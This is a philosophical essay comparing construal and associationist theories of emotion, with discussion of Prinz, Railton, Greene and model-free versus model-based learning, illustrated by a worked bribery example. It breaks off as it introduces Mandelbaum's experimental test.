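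Christine Tappolet compares emotions to sensory perceptions. She thinks that a frightened person experiences danger without needing the concept of danger, and that reasoning can't directly alter the experience, just as knowing that a pencil is straight doesn't stop it from looking bent in water. Sabine Döring takes a similar view. Roberts also calls emotions perceptions, but his construals often depend on concepts. His account seems to suit moral emotions better. A person can plausibly be frightened of a snake without any concepts, but it's hard to see how she could be indignant about a bribe without knowing what a bribe is.

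Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni think that different emotions, such as fear and anger, are different attitudes, as believing and desiring are, and that each is a felt readiness to act in a certain way. They reject all of these theories because, if every emotion were a judgement or a perception, fear and anger would be the same attitude towards different contents. On their view, the husband is angry rather than afraid because of the stance he takes towards the glance, and not, as Roberts thinks, because of how the glance looks to him.

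These disagreements don't matter much to the dispute with associationism, because none of these philosophers thinks that an emotion is just a pleasant or unpleasant feeling linked to a thing.

### The argument against associationism

Roberts and Pelser's objection to associationism in *Emotions, Character, and Associationist Psychology*, together with Roberts's account of construals, suggests the following argument:

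1. Emotions with the same valence can differ in kind.
2. An emotion can fit its object or fail to fit it.
3. Emotions support inferences.
4. Showing someone that a situation is not as it seemed can correct her emotion.
5. A pleasant or unpleasant feeling that is merely linked to a thing has none of these features.
6. So an emotion is not merely a pleasant or unpleasant feeling linked to a thing.

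The differences in kind are the weakest support for this conclusion. Anger and anxiety are both unpleasant, but Humeans can distinguish them, like guilt and grief, by their causes and the thoughts that accompany them. Premise 1 refutes only an associationist whose account uses nothing but pleasure and displeasure.

Fit is harder for associationists to explain. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who also have a chapter in Hatzimoysis's collection, imagine a growling dog. One might have reasons not to be afraid of it. Perhaps dogs can smell fear, or perhaps a good parent should set a braver example. Neither reason bears on whether the dog is fearsome, but the fact that it's a pug does. If fear of dogs is just a link between dogs and an unpleasant feeling, it can't be mistaken about pugs.

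An associationist could reply that people impose the standard of fit on emotions from outside, just as they judge cheering at a funeral to be out of place although a cheer doesn't represent anything. But the associationist would still have to explain why people judge fear by whether its object is dangerous and not, for instance, by whether it is pretty. The explanation would probably have to include some systematic connection between fear and danger, which is already more than a link between one dog and one feeling.

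Philosophers also disagree about whose standard it is. Cohen reports that Roberts wants standards that don't depend on anyone's emotional responses and rejects the idea that an emotion could be true for one person and false for another. Pål-Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, argues that whether an emotion fits depends on the agent's own cares and commitments. Premise 2 is compatible with both views, since a person can misjudge a situation even by her own standards. But if Pål-Wallin is right, the man who is pleased about his dog might not be mistaken, provided he never cared about it.

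The inferences an angry person can draw are the most direct evidence against bare links. D'Arms and Jacobson accept that anyone who is angry *that* something happened must believe that it happened. If the husband is angry that his wife flirted with a colleague, he can infer that she flirted with somebody, and that if the colleague is married, she flirted with a married man. Bare links among "wife", "colleague" and an unpleasant feeling don't support these inferences because they leave out who did what to whom.

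A Humean will say that the inferences belong to the husband's belief, and that his anger is only a feeling the belief causes. But he might stop believing that she flirted and still be angry with her, for looking, for the rest of the evening. His anger would then seem to have kept its structure without the belief. This is some evidence for Roberts, although a Humean might answer that the husband is still thinking of her flirting, and that the thought can upset him even if he doesn't believe it.

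Greenspan's example also illustrates correction. The husband learns that the other man is his wife's colleague, and that they exchanged glances because someone else at the party had just committed a professional faux pas. His jealousy was understandable but is no longer appropriate. If it fades, it does so without repeated pleasant experiences of his wife glancing at other men. So premise 4 counts against both bare links and the claim that feelings change *only* through new pairings.

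But Hume accepted something very like premise 4. D'Arms and Jacobson quote his view that a passion is unreasonable only when a false judgement accompanies it, and that our passions yield as soon as we see that the judgement is false. On this view, the news corrects the husband's judgement, and his anger ends because its cause is gone. Roberts would say that the news changes how the glance looks, and that this change is the end of the anger. Both accounts predict that the husband will calm down, so the fact that he does isn't evidence for one over the other.

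All four features are therefore evidence against the claim that emotions are bare associative structures. The inferences are the strongest evidence and the differences in kind the weakest. But none of the four is evidence against the claim that people *acquire* emotions by associative learning. To rule that out, Roberts and Pelser would need the further premise that no amount of experience with pairings could teach anyone a pattern with places for an offender, an offence and a victim.

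Ronald de Sousa offers a detailed suggestion about how experience could teach people to perceive significance. He proposes that children learn emotions by association with what he calls paradigm scenarios. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a paradigm scenario combines a type of situation, including the characteristic objects of an emotion, with the responses that count as normal in it. Children learn these scenarios first from daily life and later from stories, and literature can go on refining them in adulthood. A small girl who has often seen somebody snatch a toy, and seen what everyone did next, may come to see later events as snatchings. One may wonder whether this counts as associative learning, since it is much richer than linking a bell with meat powder, but the girl still learns a structured way of seeing events from experience.

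### Animals and infants

Dogs and babies can be afraid, although neither can think that something is dangerous in the way an adult can. Cohen regards this as one of the more serious objections to accounts like Roberts's. Roberts replies that emotions are perceptions, not thoughts, so having them doesn't require language. But he also holds that these perceptions have a conceptual or propositional structure, and it isn't obvious that a creature without language could have perceptions of that kind.

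Lacewing suggests a partial way out. He thinks Roberts's arguments that human emotions are propositional show only that they are conceptual. Even a primitive emotion has an object, grounds and a concern. An adult may experience her emotion in terms of concepts, but when we describe the structure of a baby's emotion, the concepts are only ours. Lacewing adds that nobody has yet worked out how the conceptual and nonconceptual parts of an emotion fit together, though philosophers have the same difficulty with ordinary perception.

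Roberts also accepts that fear of heights is largely independent of the concept of danger. This seems sensible, but it makes construals a very mixed group, ranging from a toddler's recoil at the top of the stairs to a Christian's love for a stranger in whom she sees Christ. As Roberts broadens the idea of construal to cover the toddler, it explains less about the Christian. And if a dog's fear needs no concepts, an associationist account could be correct for that fear even if it is wrong about resentment.

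### Fear of flying

D'Arms and Jacobson call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists despite a conflicting judgement. People who are afraid of flying typically know that the drive to the airport is riskier. They don't worry when their friends fly, and they don't buy insurance when they have to fly themselves. It is hard to maintain that they really believe flying is very dangerous. Roberts's simple explanation is that they see it as dangerous while judging that it isn't.

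D'Arms and Jacobson think this explanation is too simple. They want to explain evaluative concepts, such as the shameful and the fearsome, in terms of the emotions that go with them. Philippa Foot objected to Hume that such explanations are circular if the emotions already include the thoughts they are supposed to explain. For example, anger could not explain the idea of a culpable offence if being angry already meant seeing something as a culpable offence. So D'Arms and Jacobson's account works only if at least some emotions don't include such thoughts.

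D'Arms and Jacobson object first that Roberts's claim may be empty. If being afraid of something is enough to count as construing it as dangerous, then it's trivially true that fear involves a construal of danger. Their example is a football fan who is proud of his team's victory. Foot held that people can be proud only of what they believe to be splendid and in some way their own. The fan doesn't believe that he won the match. Perhaps he *construes* the victory as his own, but D'Arms and Jacobson suspect that it is "his" only in the sense that he can be proud of it.

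Roberts could answer that there is other evidence of construals. Someone who sees the duck-rabbit as a rabbit can point to the ears. Similarly, the fan talks about what "we" did in the second half. He would be less proud if he learned that the referee had taken a bribe, and he might be ashamed if other supporters wrecked a train on the way home. This is evidence of how he sees his relation to the team, not just of his pleasure at the result. D'Arms and Jacobson might reply that this is just how proud people behave, so the answer weakens their objection but does not refute it.

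Their other objection starts from the fact that only some emotions are recalcitrant, meaning that they persist even when the person knows they don't fit the situation. They coin the term "tenure rage" for anger at being denied a permanent university post. Tenure rage always includes the thought that one didn't get tenure, but only because they define it that way. They call such emotions cognitive sharpenings. People don't go on having tenure rage once they learn that they got tenure, and they don't feel homesick while knowing that they are at home. But they often stay afraid when they know they are safe.

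D'Arms and Jacobson explain this by supposing that fear, anger, jealousy and some other emotions come from special-purpose systems that evolved to deal with recurring problems. These systems evaluate situations without using concepts, so their evaluations can persistently conflict with a person's judgement. The most common phobias concern things like snakes, insects and heights, which were plausibly dangerous to our ancestors. D'Arms and Jacobson argue that if fear consisted partly of a thought about danger, it would be unclear why that thought keeps coming back after the person has rejected it, since most rejected thoughts don't.

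A construal theorist may reply that most rejected thoughts aren't perceptions. D'Arms and Jacobson think this reply isn't available to him, because anyone who defines emotions by concepts can no longer compare them to optical illusions. But some perceptions depend on concepts and still persist when we try to change them. A fluent reader of English had to learn to read the word "dog", but now she can't see it as meaningless marks, however hard she tries.

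D'Arms and Jacobson concede a good deal about *moral* emotions. They treat resentment, in one of its ordinary senses, as a cognitive sharpening of anger that includes the thought that someone has wronged you. A lecturer who accepts that the committee's decision was just may still be angry with her senior colleagues, but D'Arms and Jacobson doubt that she will still resent them. Their provisional list of natural emotions also omits gratitude, though it includes guilt and shame. So even if Roberts is wrong about fear, he could be right about resentment and perhaps gratitude, which matter more to his argument about the moral life.

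Perceptual theories must also explain why recalcitrant emotions seem irrational, since nobody is irrational for seeing a pencil in water as bent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Bennett Helm argues that these theories therefore make recalcitrant fear seem less irrational than it is. He thinks that to be afraid of something is to feel that it deserves attention and action, so a person who also judges that it doesn't is in conflict with herself. Roberts can say something similar, because the frightened passenger's construal rests on her own concern for her life and tends to move her to act.

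An associationist can explain why her fear of flying persists more easily than why she herself says it isn't rational. Perhaps a very bumpy flight once led her to associate flying with fear, and such a link doesn't respond to accident statistics. But a mere link wouldn't conflict with her judgement any more than a headache would.

### Whether the value comes first

Some philosophers, including Jean Moritz Müller, object that an emotion can't be how a person perceives significance, because she must have grasped the significance already. Suppose Mary is afraid of a dog because it is dangerous. The danger is her reason for being afraid, and she can't respond to a reason she isn't aware of, just as she can't infer rain from a grey sky without first seeing that the sky is grey. So her awareness of the danger comes before her fear. Müller compares emotions to acts such as thanking and criticizing.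 It makes sense to criticize someone only in response to something she has apparently done wrong.

Jonathan Mitchell replies that nobody has given a convincing account of this earlier awareness. If someone steps into the road and suddenly sees a car coming at her, she is terrified at once. She doesn't seem to notice a danger first and then react to it. Müller thinks this sequence may be too fast to notice. The pedestrian can go back over the event in her imagination, changing the car's speed or distance until she discovers what frightened her, which may have been the threat of a collision she couldn't avoid.

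This exercise could well show *what* she was responding to. It is weaker evidence that she perceived the threat before she was afraid, since she would presumably get the same result if her fear was how she perceived it.

Mitchell's side could also point out that people often give reasons that don't mention value. Mary might say that she is afraid because the dog is aggressive and has sharp teeth. Müller answers that these features would please a woman who relied on the dog to guard her property. They are reasons for fear only because they make the dog dangerous, so Mary must already have seen them as dangerous. But Roberts can explain the difference between the two women by their concerns, since Mary wants to avoid being bitten and the other woman wants her property protected. Each sees the same teeth in terms of what she cares about, so Roberts doesn't need a separate, prior perception of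 value.

Roberts can't reject arguments of this kind altogether, because he uses one himself against Jesse Prinz, who thinks that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body. Cohen reports that Roberts objects that a person must have detected a threat before her body can react to it. Müller would agree, and add that she must have detected it before she can be afraid. But Roberts thinks that detecting the threat in the light of one's concerns is already being afraid.

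Müller and Roberts disagree about whether seeing a situation's significance can itself be an emotion, not only about when to start using the word "fear". On Roberts's account, at least one way of seeing that significance is an emotion, while Müller's account implies that a person could in principle see all of it and have no emotion about it.

### Where the feeling goes

Associationists start with feeling and have trouble explaining meaning. Roberts has roughly the opposite problem, because he holds that people can have emotions they don't feel, as when a man is angry with his brother for years without realizing it. On his account, to feel an emotion is to construe oneself as having it.

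Lacewing finds this unclear. People often realize only afterwards how frightened they were. The fear surely felt like something at the time, although they weren't thinking of themselves as frightened. Roberts says that each emotion has a characteristic tone, which he calls its mood. But Lacewing asks whether an unfelt emotion also has a mood, and Roberts doesn't seem to have a clear answer. Lacewing also points out that people can be more or less aware of an emotion, and that it is hard to see how someone could construe himself as angry to a certain degree.

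Snow has a different doubt, about Roberts's claim that for some emotions, including indignation, a lack of proper motivation strongly suggests that the emotion is absent. Roberts adds that if the person feels the emotion anyway, the feeling is a sham. Snow replies that someone might be mildly but genuinely indignant about a slight and do nothing, out of resignation or forbearance. Her example isn't decisive, because a forbearing person may well have the motive and restrain it. A resigned person is a better case, since she may still mind the slight but no longer wish to act.

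"Concern" is also hard to define. Roberts describes concerns as dispositions to have emotions. Someone who cares about her son is happy when he does well and afraid when he is in danger. But if caring is only such a disposition, then calling an emotion a concern-based construal just means that it is a construal based on a disposition to have emotions, which doesn't explain much. Defining concerns as desires seems more informative, but a person may want to see the rabbit in the duck-rabbit, and see it, without feeling any emotion. Roberts needs a kind of caring that he can describe without mentioning emotions and that still always gives rise to them.

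Metapsychology's review of the 2013 book *Emotions in the Moral Life* questions whether all emotions are connected with value, citing the joy of listening to music. This objection looks weaker, because the listener presumably cares about the music even if the joy has nothing to do with morality.

Cohen explains that Roberts treats feeling, or affect, as a feature of the construal, and motivation as a product of the emotion. Roberts also thinks it matters morally what the feeling moves a person to do. Two people might feel equally bad at the sight of a beggar. One gives him money because he is hungry, and the other crosses the road to stop feeling bad. If pity were only an unpleasant feeling, crossing the road would be as good a response as any, provided it stopped the feeling.

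Greenspan thinks that feelings themselves can evaluate, which neither side usually allows; her slogan in Hatzimoysis's collection is "Affect evaluates!" By affect she means more than a pleasant or unpleasant tone. On her view, an emotion is a feeling with evaluative content. A proposition can express that content, but the person needn't have a separate thought. The husband's discomfort would itself be an evaluation of the glance as a slight. If she is right, Roberts and Pelser are correct that *mere* affect can't make up an emotion, but an associationist could reply that the feelings people learn are seldom mere affect.

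## A third view: affective learning as a way of tracking value

Associationists and construal theorists have mostly assumed that a feeling has no meaning apart from thoughts. Greenspan rejects this assumption, as do Jesse Prinz and Peter Railton. Prinz holds that a bodily feeling can be about danger or loss without containing a concept of either. Railton holds that ordinary learning can make people's feelings sensitive to what is actually good and bad. If they are correct, emotions that people acquire largely by association could still be right or wrong about the world.

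### What a racing heart represents

In his essay in Hatzimoysis's collection, Prinz starts from what he calls the Emotion Problem. Emotions have objects and interact with reasoning, which suggests they are something like judgements, but some of them seem to begin before any judgement. Prinz cites the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux on a pathway that bypasses the cortex, running from primitive visual areas to the amygdala, which helps set off bodily reactions. A coiled shape can make a hiker's heart race by this route before she has recognized a snake. Prinz thinks she is already afraid, because her state feels like fear and a snake is the sort of thing that causes fear.

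To explain how such a state could mean anything, Prinz borrows an account of mental representation from the philosopher Fred Dretske. On this account, a mental state represents what it is "set up to be set off by". A smoke detector beeps if someone lights a match near it, but its makers built it to detect fires, so the match causes a false alarm. The beep means roughly that there is smoke from a fire here now, although no part of the beep means "smoke" or "here".

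Prinz applies this to fear in four steps:

1. An emotion is an inner response to changes in the body, as William James and Carl Lange proposed in the 1880s. In fear, these changes include a racing heart and preparations to run or freeze.
2. Snakes, looming objects, darkness and threatening faces all produce much the same bodily pattern.
3. These things don't look alike. They produce the same pattern because they were all dangerous to our ancestors.
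4. The inner state that registers the pattern therefore has the function of detecting danger, and so it represents danger.

Prinz calls such a state an embodied appraisal. A baby can have one without any concept of danger. The account also gives associationists a standard they lacked for when a feeling is mistaken. Fear of a pug is a false alarm because of the history of fear, not because of a rule that people impose from outside.

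Roberts objected that a person must detect a threat before her body can react to it. Prinz can reply that the hiker's visual system has detected only a shape, and that her bodily reaction is the first thing in her to represent the shape as dangerous. This reply seems fair for snakes, but it is less clear that it works for guilt or jealousy, since early visual processing can't detect an infidelity.

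Prinz explains these emotions using what he calls calibration files. He suggests that jealousy may be a blend of simpler bodily states, such as those of fear, anger and sadness. Over time, a man collects a mental file of things that trigger it, such as the thought that his lover has been unfaithful, her late returns, or somebody else's cologne on her shirt. Because the things in the file are signs of infidelity, the bodily state comes to represent infidelity. The thoughts in the file cause the jealousy, but Prinz says they are not part of it, just as the man's eyes can help cause his jealousy without being part of it.

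Similarly, the man who left his gate open might be in much the same bodily state as his grieving neighbour. On Prinz's account, he would feel guilt because thoughts of his own wrongdoing caused that state. The account is neat but leaves two difficulties.

One problem is that a bodily state, like a beep, has no parts, so it can't distinguish indignation at Audrey for wronging Max from indignation at Max for wronging Audrey. Prinz thinks a feeling acquires its particular object by being linked with a thought, perhaps in the way the mind binds a voice to a moving face. But then the thought supplies all the information about who did what to whom, and Prinz is in roughly the same position as Hume.

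The other difficulty is deciding what a learned feeling was set up to detect. Suppose a girl's parents scold her whenever she accepts sweets for keeping her brother's secrets. As an adult, she feels uncomfortable when people offer her things in return for silence. Her discomfort might represent bribes or scoldings, since the two always went together, and Dretske's formula doesn't obviously settle which. If it represents scoldings, her feeling tracks something real but gives her no insight into bribery.

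### The lawyer and the siblings

Whatever feelings represent, we can ask how well learning shapes them. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) argues that intuitions, which he defines as spontaneous assessments reached without deliberating, come from a flexible learning system. This system builds and updates a many-dimensional "evaluative landscape" to guide decisions. He rejects the view of several psychologists, who had traced moral intuitions to fast, automatic reactions.

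His main illustration is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial, whose story Greene (2017) retells in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*. She has presented overwhelming evidence in her usual meticulous, detached style, but she increasingly senses that she isn't reaching the jury, though she can't at first say why. Eventually she drops the style, looks each juror in the eye, speaks from conviction and wins. The jurors had found her earlier manner cold and condescending.

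The lawyer's unease drew on years of dealing with people, and she reached her decision by going back and forth between that unease and conscious thought. She wasn't acting from habit, because her habit was the problem, and she didn't work out the solution from the facts in front of her. Joshua Greene, the psychologist who retells the story, compares her with chess experts, who see certain moves as good and don't consider the bad moves that weaker players favour.

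Railton calls this kind of sensitivity attunement. The term need not imply that the feeling already contains the reason for acting. In *Attunement and Reason*, Wu defines attunement as an agent's readiness to attend to something, and argues that people can act on reasons only if they attend to them. On that definition, the lawyer's unease would count as attunement even if all it did was make her look at the jurors instead of her notes.

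Railton also reinterprets a well-known story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Julie and Mark, an adult sister and brother, decide to have sex once, using several forms of birth control. They hope to enjoy it and become closer, and things work out well. Most people condemn what they did, even when they struggle to give a coherent reason, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) report in their critical re-examination, *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, that many have taken the story as a powerful illustration of Hume's view that moral judgements come directly from feelings.

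Railton thinks that people's feelings about the story are more sensible than their explanations. The siblings risked damaging their relationship. The fact that no harm came of it doesn't show that the risk was a good idea, just as surviving Russian roulette doesn't show that it was a good idea to play. Someone could sense this without being able to put it into words.

This shows that condemning the siblings could be reasonable, but not that people condemn them *because* they have learned about such risks. Greene suggests that the aversion comes at least partly from evolution, since close relatives who mate are likely to have diseased offspring. That danger hardly applies to a couple using several forms of birth control. So people might reach a sensible verdict through a feeling that responds to something else. Researchers could test this by convincing people that the relationship was never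 at risk and seeing whether they still condemn the siblings.

### Rats that explore while resting

Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, argues that people acquire moral understanding through the same general processes by which they learn about the physical and social world. He has since discussed the idea in relation to AI systems on a Future of Life Institute podcast. He uses stories to make his case, but some of his most striking evidence comes from rats in mazes.

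A rat exploring a maze builds an internal map of it. When the rat later rests or sleeps, parts of this map become active again. Researchers found activity that corresponded to directions the rat had never run in, and the activity concentrated on parts of the maze that it had explored less. The rats even seemed to construct shortcuts they had never taken. If they were only strengthening their habits, one would expect them to replay the routes they had used most. When an awake rat approaches a fork, activity in its map runs briefly ahead down each arm. If the rat chooses an arm and doesn't hear the expected click of the food tray, the activity can spread back down the other arm, and the rat turns round.

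Railton sees this as support for an updated version of Hume's view. Hume thought that the mind uses imagination to extend patterns in its experience to new cases, and then revises its expectations when they fail. He gave sympathy a similar role. By imagining herself in someone else's position, a person comes to approve of things that benefit people other than herself and her friends.

For Railton, learning counts as moral when what people learn has features that most moral theories recognize. What they learn should be impartial, general, consistent, independent of anyone's special authority, and concerned with harm and benefit for their own sake. It should also guide thought and action. A person who learned in this way would do more than absorb her community's norms, and might come to reject some of them.

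The rat studies are good evidence that learning from experience can produce more than a record of which things occurred together. They are much weaker evidence about morality, because a rat that imagines a shortcut to food is not imagining what the shortcut would be like for another rat. Railton needs sympathy, or something like it, to extend his account from this kind of learning to morality, and people's sympathy is notoriously uneven.

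### Two ways of valuing a present

Computer scientists distinguish two ways an animal or a machine can learn what to do. According to Greene, the psychologists Molly Crockett and Fiery Cushman independently proposed in 2013 that this distinction explains much of moral judgement.

A *model-free* learner stores a value for each kind of act in each kind of situation, based on how well that act has turned out before. Suppose a rat turns right out of a red room and finds cheese. Next time it is in the red room, it will feel an urge to turn right. Reaching the red room then becomes rewarding in itself, so if the rat got there by turning left out of a blue room, it comes to like turning left in the blue room. By extending this chain, the rat can find its way through a whole maze without any idea of where it is going.

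A *model-based* learner stores information about what leads to what. To choose, it works out the likely consequences of each act and how much it wants them. This takes more memory and effort, and each extra step can introduce an error. But if someone blocks a passage in the maze or moves the cheese, the learner only has to update the information it has stored.

The woman whose employer gave her a watch could evaluate his presents in either way. Suppose that accepting presents from him has a stored value of 0.8 for her, on a scale from −1 to 1, because it has always been pleasant. Suppose also that she learns at a rate of 0.3, by the same kind of error correction as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

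new value = old value + 0.3 × (outcome − old value)

If she accepts a present and it turns out as badly as possible, at −1, the stored value becomes

0.8 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.8) = 0.26.

She still feels mildly positive about the next present. If that one turns out equally badly, the value becomes

0.26 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.26) = −0.118.

Her feeling turns negative only after two bad experiences. Even if the shock of hearing about the time sheets counts as the first, she will need another before she stops warming to his presents.

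Now suppose she evaluates the watch with a model. At first she thinks there is a 90% chance that her employer is being kind, which she values at 1, and a 10% chance that he wants something improper from her, which she values at −1. The watch is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 to her, the same as before. After she hears the news, she puts the chance of kindness at 2%. The watch is now worth 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96, and she hasn't had to accept anything else from him.

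Sudden indignation need not be model-based. A model-free learner stores values for acts in particular situations, and the woman may already have a strongly negative value for accepting bribes. If the news makes her classify the gift as a bribe, she can use that value immediately, so her feeling would change at once even though none of her stored values had changed. But this explanation depends mostly on her recognizing that a watch in a nice box is a bribe, and a table of stored values doesn't explain how she does that.

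The two methods could also work together. If she lies awake imagining what her employer will ask of her, the imagined scenes might change her stored values much as real experiences would. If the scenes are vivid enough, she might flinch at the sight of the box after two such nights. This is speculative, but the findings on resting rats make it less far-fetched, and it would explain how a learned feeling could gradually come to match what someone already knows.

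### What Greene accepts and what he doesn't

Greene calls his reply to Railton friendly. He agrees that people learn many of their moral intuitions, that the learning is sophisticated, and that intuitions serve them fairly well in everyday life. He also says he has come to doubt his earlier suggestion that evolution gave people a special aversion to hurting others at close quarters. But he thinks Railton's optimism gets the emphasis wrong, for three main reasons.

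The first concerns flexibility. A very flexible process, which takes account of thousands of experiences over many years, can produce an intuition that is still rigid when someone uses it. People can overrule a feeling of horror, but the feeling doesn't go away just because the circumstances are unusual. Greene grants that people often weigh their intuitions carefully, as the lawyer did, but he doubts that this helps much if they don't know which intuitions are faulty. Weighing a good intuition against a bad one may just lead them to a compromise between the two, or to follow whichever is stronger.

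Greene's second point is that good intuitions require learning from a sufficiently representative set of cases. What counts as representative depends on what the learner will do later. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean, but not for ice fishing in Manitoba.

Finally, good intuitions require a good trainer. A trainer is anything that provides feedback, including other people's approval or a person's own pleasure and pain, and it is good only if its feedback matches the values the learner ultimately cares about. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't taste. Each meal is delicious, so the rat quickly learns to keep eating the food that is killing it. A rat with a model would make the same mistake, but someone could explain the danger to it if it understood English.

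Greene thinks bad training is common in moral disputes between groups. Within a group, most people learn not to hit, steal or break promises, and the others reward them for it. But they also learn which opinions about abortion or climate change their group approves of. Greene says that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. This is right if each side counts as one intuition, but not if each person does, since the mistaken side may be small.

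Greene also changes the story of the lawyer. In Railton's version, her client belongs to a disadvantaged minority, and she subtly warns the jurors against racial prejudice. Greene adds a prosecutor who is even better attuned to the jurors and plays on their fears and prejudices so skilfully that they convict an innocent man. The lawyer's success therefore shows that she could read jurors, and her use of that skill for justice is an extra feature of the story.

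This is a strong objection, but Railton partly anticipated it by naming racism as a serious failing of affective intuition. He also points out that many Americans have changed their minds about same-sex marriage, probably because they came to feel a connection with gay relatives, friends and colleagues. Greene finds this plausible but thinks it may be a special case, because gay people are regularly born into families hostile to them, whereas white parents with strong racial prejudices don't unexpectedly have a black child. If so, feelings can correct a group's prejudices when its members have the right experiences, but prejudice often prevents those experiences.

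### The man on the footbridge

Greene's main example of bad data is the footbridge case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path, which will kill him. Most people think pushing him would be wrong. In a companion case, someone can flip a switch to send the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people find this less bad than pushing the man. The difference shows up across many cultures, although very few people can coherently justify it.

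Greene explains it by what people have learned about violence. The reaction to the footbridge case seems to depend on the killer acting intentionally and using the force of his own body. People learn from their own experience and from others that such acts distress the victim and bring punishment on the attacker, and so come to recoil from them. This lesson is useful because violence nearly always has bad consequences. But in the footbridge case, by stipulation, the violent act has the best consequences available. Greene compares this to turning the maze of everyday life upside down. A feeling people learned where violence does harm can't be expected to be a good guide to a case where violence saves a net four lives.

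The drawback, in his view, is that philosophers have used such feelings to reject consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. He illustrates this with imaginary rats that philosophize about why they keep pressing a lever when they no longer want the food it delivers. One claims to be following a duty to press, the "rat-a-gorical imperative" of his title. Another thinks that any rat who can leave such a lever alone must have a bad character. A third notices that pressing does nobody any good and decides, a little uneasily, to take a rest.

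Comparing horror at the footbridge case to a rat's habit of pressing a lever for food assumes that pushing people off bridges is bad only because of what usually follows. If so, the horror is pointless when something better follows, just as the rat has no reason to press the lever once it is full. Greene's opponents reject this assumption, and many people think it is wrong to use a man to stop a trolley whatever follows. If they are right, the horror may be tracking that wrong rather than misleading us. The origin of the feeling doesn't settle this, because people could have learned to recoil from violence by seeing its effects and, in the process, become sensitive to something else about violence.

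Greene anticipates the objection that the preference for saving more lives is just another intuition. He replies that it is a different kind of intuition because it attaches value to a goal, not to a type of act. The difference is real and explains why the preference adapts so easily to new situations. But it doesn't show that the goal is correct, and the example of the poisoned rat shows that bad training can spoil goals too.

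Railton offers a case that makes Greene's explanation look incomplete. A terrorist with a bomb is about to board a bus, and a passenger can save everyone on board by pushing an innocent person into him, so that both fall out and die in the explosion. When Railton informally polled people, most approved of the push. This act is also intentional and requires a push, so people's feelings must respond to more than those features. Greene replies that the case is complicated and the context may make the negative reaction easier to override. He insists that whatever else the feelings respond to, they will be unreliable in cases unlike the ones people learned from. That seems right, but it is a narrower conclusion than the claim that a crude aversion to pushing explains people's judgements.

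### Good learning and reasons for trust

Even if Railton is right about how well people learn, it doesn't follow that they should rely on the results. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, makes this objection to him directly. It grants that moral intuitions come from surprisingly sophisticated learning mechanisms, but argues that a philosopher who uses an intuition as a premise must still explain why that particular intuition is trustworthy. Eckl (2025) draws a similar lesson in *Taking Our Feelings Towards Animals Seriously*. Eckl argues that if people can't think about morality without using feelings, they must re-examine those feelings more closely, because any bias in them will affect the rest of their moral thinking.

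Railton can accept most of this. In a passage Greene quotes, Railton says that statistical learning and empathy "are not magic" and that, like perception, they provide only provisional justification, which further evidence can defeat. A person doesn't have to prove that her eyes work before she believes there is a dog in the garden. She needs to check only if something seems wrong, and perhaps the same is true of her sense that a colleague is being cheated.

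The comparison with perception helps Railton only up to a point, because eyesight is much easier to check than feeling. Someone who isn't sure about the dog can walk over and touch it. If she isn't sure whether a present is a bribe, she can find out more about the giver, but once she has all the facts, she can often test her feeling about them only against other feelings, or against principles that she accepts partly because they feel right. Similarly, the jury's verdict confirmed that the lawyer had understood the jurors, but it couldn't confirm that acquitting her client was just.

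### Rescue or concession

Prinz and Railton should encourage associationists considerably. Roberts and Pelser's objection was strongest against feelings merely linked to things. Prinz shows how a feeling acquired through conditioning could be mistaken about its object. Railton describes learning that begins with simple expectations and errors and ends with a model of possibilities the learner has never experienced. If people can acquire their sense of kindness and betrayal in this way, the claim that they learn emotions by association is true and much more interesting than its critics supposed. Railton admits that the learner must start with some unlearned dispositions, but Hume said the same about pride.

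A construal theorist will answer that this supports the construal view. The woman's model represents her employer as giving her the watch *so that* she will keep quiet. It has places for a giver, a present and a purpose, the sort of pattern Roberts calls a grammar. It also has to assign a value of −1 to being used, and a woman who didn't mind being used would assign some other value, so the model needs something very like a concern. Her evaluation depends on how she understands the situation and on what she cares about, which is nearly what Roberts said an emotion was. Associationism is then left only as a theory of where such construals come from.

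The construal theorist seems to have the stronger argument about structure, because no one has explained how a learner could revise its evaluation on hearing about a motive without representing the motive. But the associationist's claim about learning still stands, and it is important because Roberts has said relatively little about how a child gets from pleasant and unpleasant experiences to a sense of what a bribe is. Error-driven learning is at least a serious candidate for part of the explanation.

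Greene unintentionally offers a way to combine the two accounts. He generally treats intuitions as model-free, but he allows in a footnote that some may come from unconscious models, as in language. Fluent speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, often without being able to say why. What they have learned from experience is highly structured. It is also hard to change. If the rules of English changed overnight, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong. A sense of gratitude or betrayal could be like this, both quick and hard to change by argument, as associationists expect, and with the kind of pattern that Roberts describes.

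Even so, one disagreement would remain. Suppose the employer dies the day after giving the woman the watch, before he can ask anything of her, and her colleague gets his wages back. Nothing bad will come of the watch, so a model that predicts only consequences gives her no reason to feel differently about it. Yet it was a bribe, and she may well be indignant when she finds out. Railton could follow Hume and say that she disapproves of the employer's character because such characters *tend* to do harm, even when chance prevents it. That explains why she might think badly of him. But her indignation seems to be about what he tried to do to her and her colleague, and it is hard to see how a general tendency could explain that.

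## Whether learned feelings change when their meaning changes

The woman with the watch became indignant as soon as she learned one fact. Philosophers can invent such examples to suit their theories, so it helps to check how people's learned feelings actually behave. Psychologists have studied this by giving people, and sometimes rats, a new like or dislike, then changing what they know or need and measuring whether the feeling changes.

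### Mandelbaum's test

Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, proposes using such experiments to find out how the mind stores a feeling. A bare link between two things weakens only when one appears without the other (extinction) or with something of the opposite valence (counterconditioning). So if reasons or evidence change a feeling, the mind isn't storing it as a bare link.

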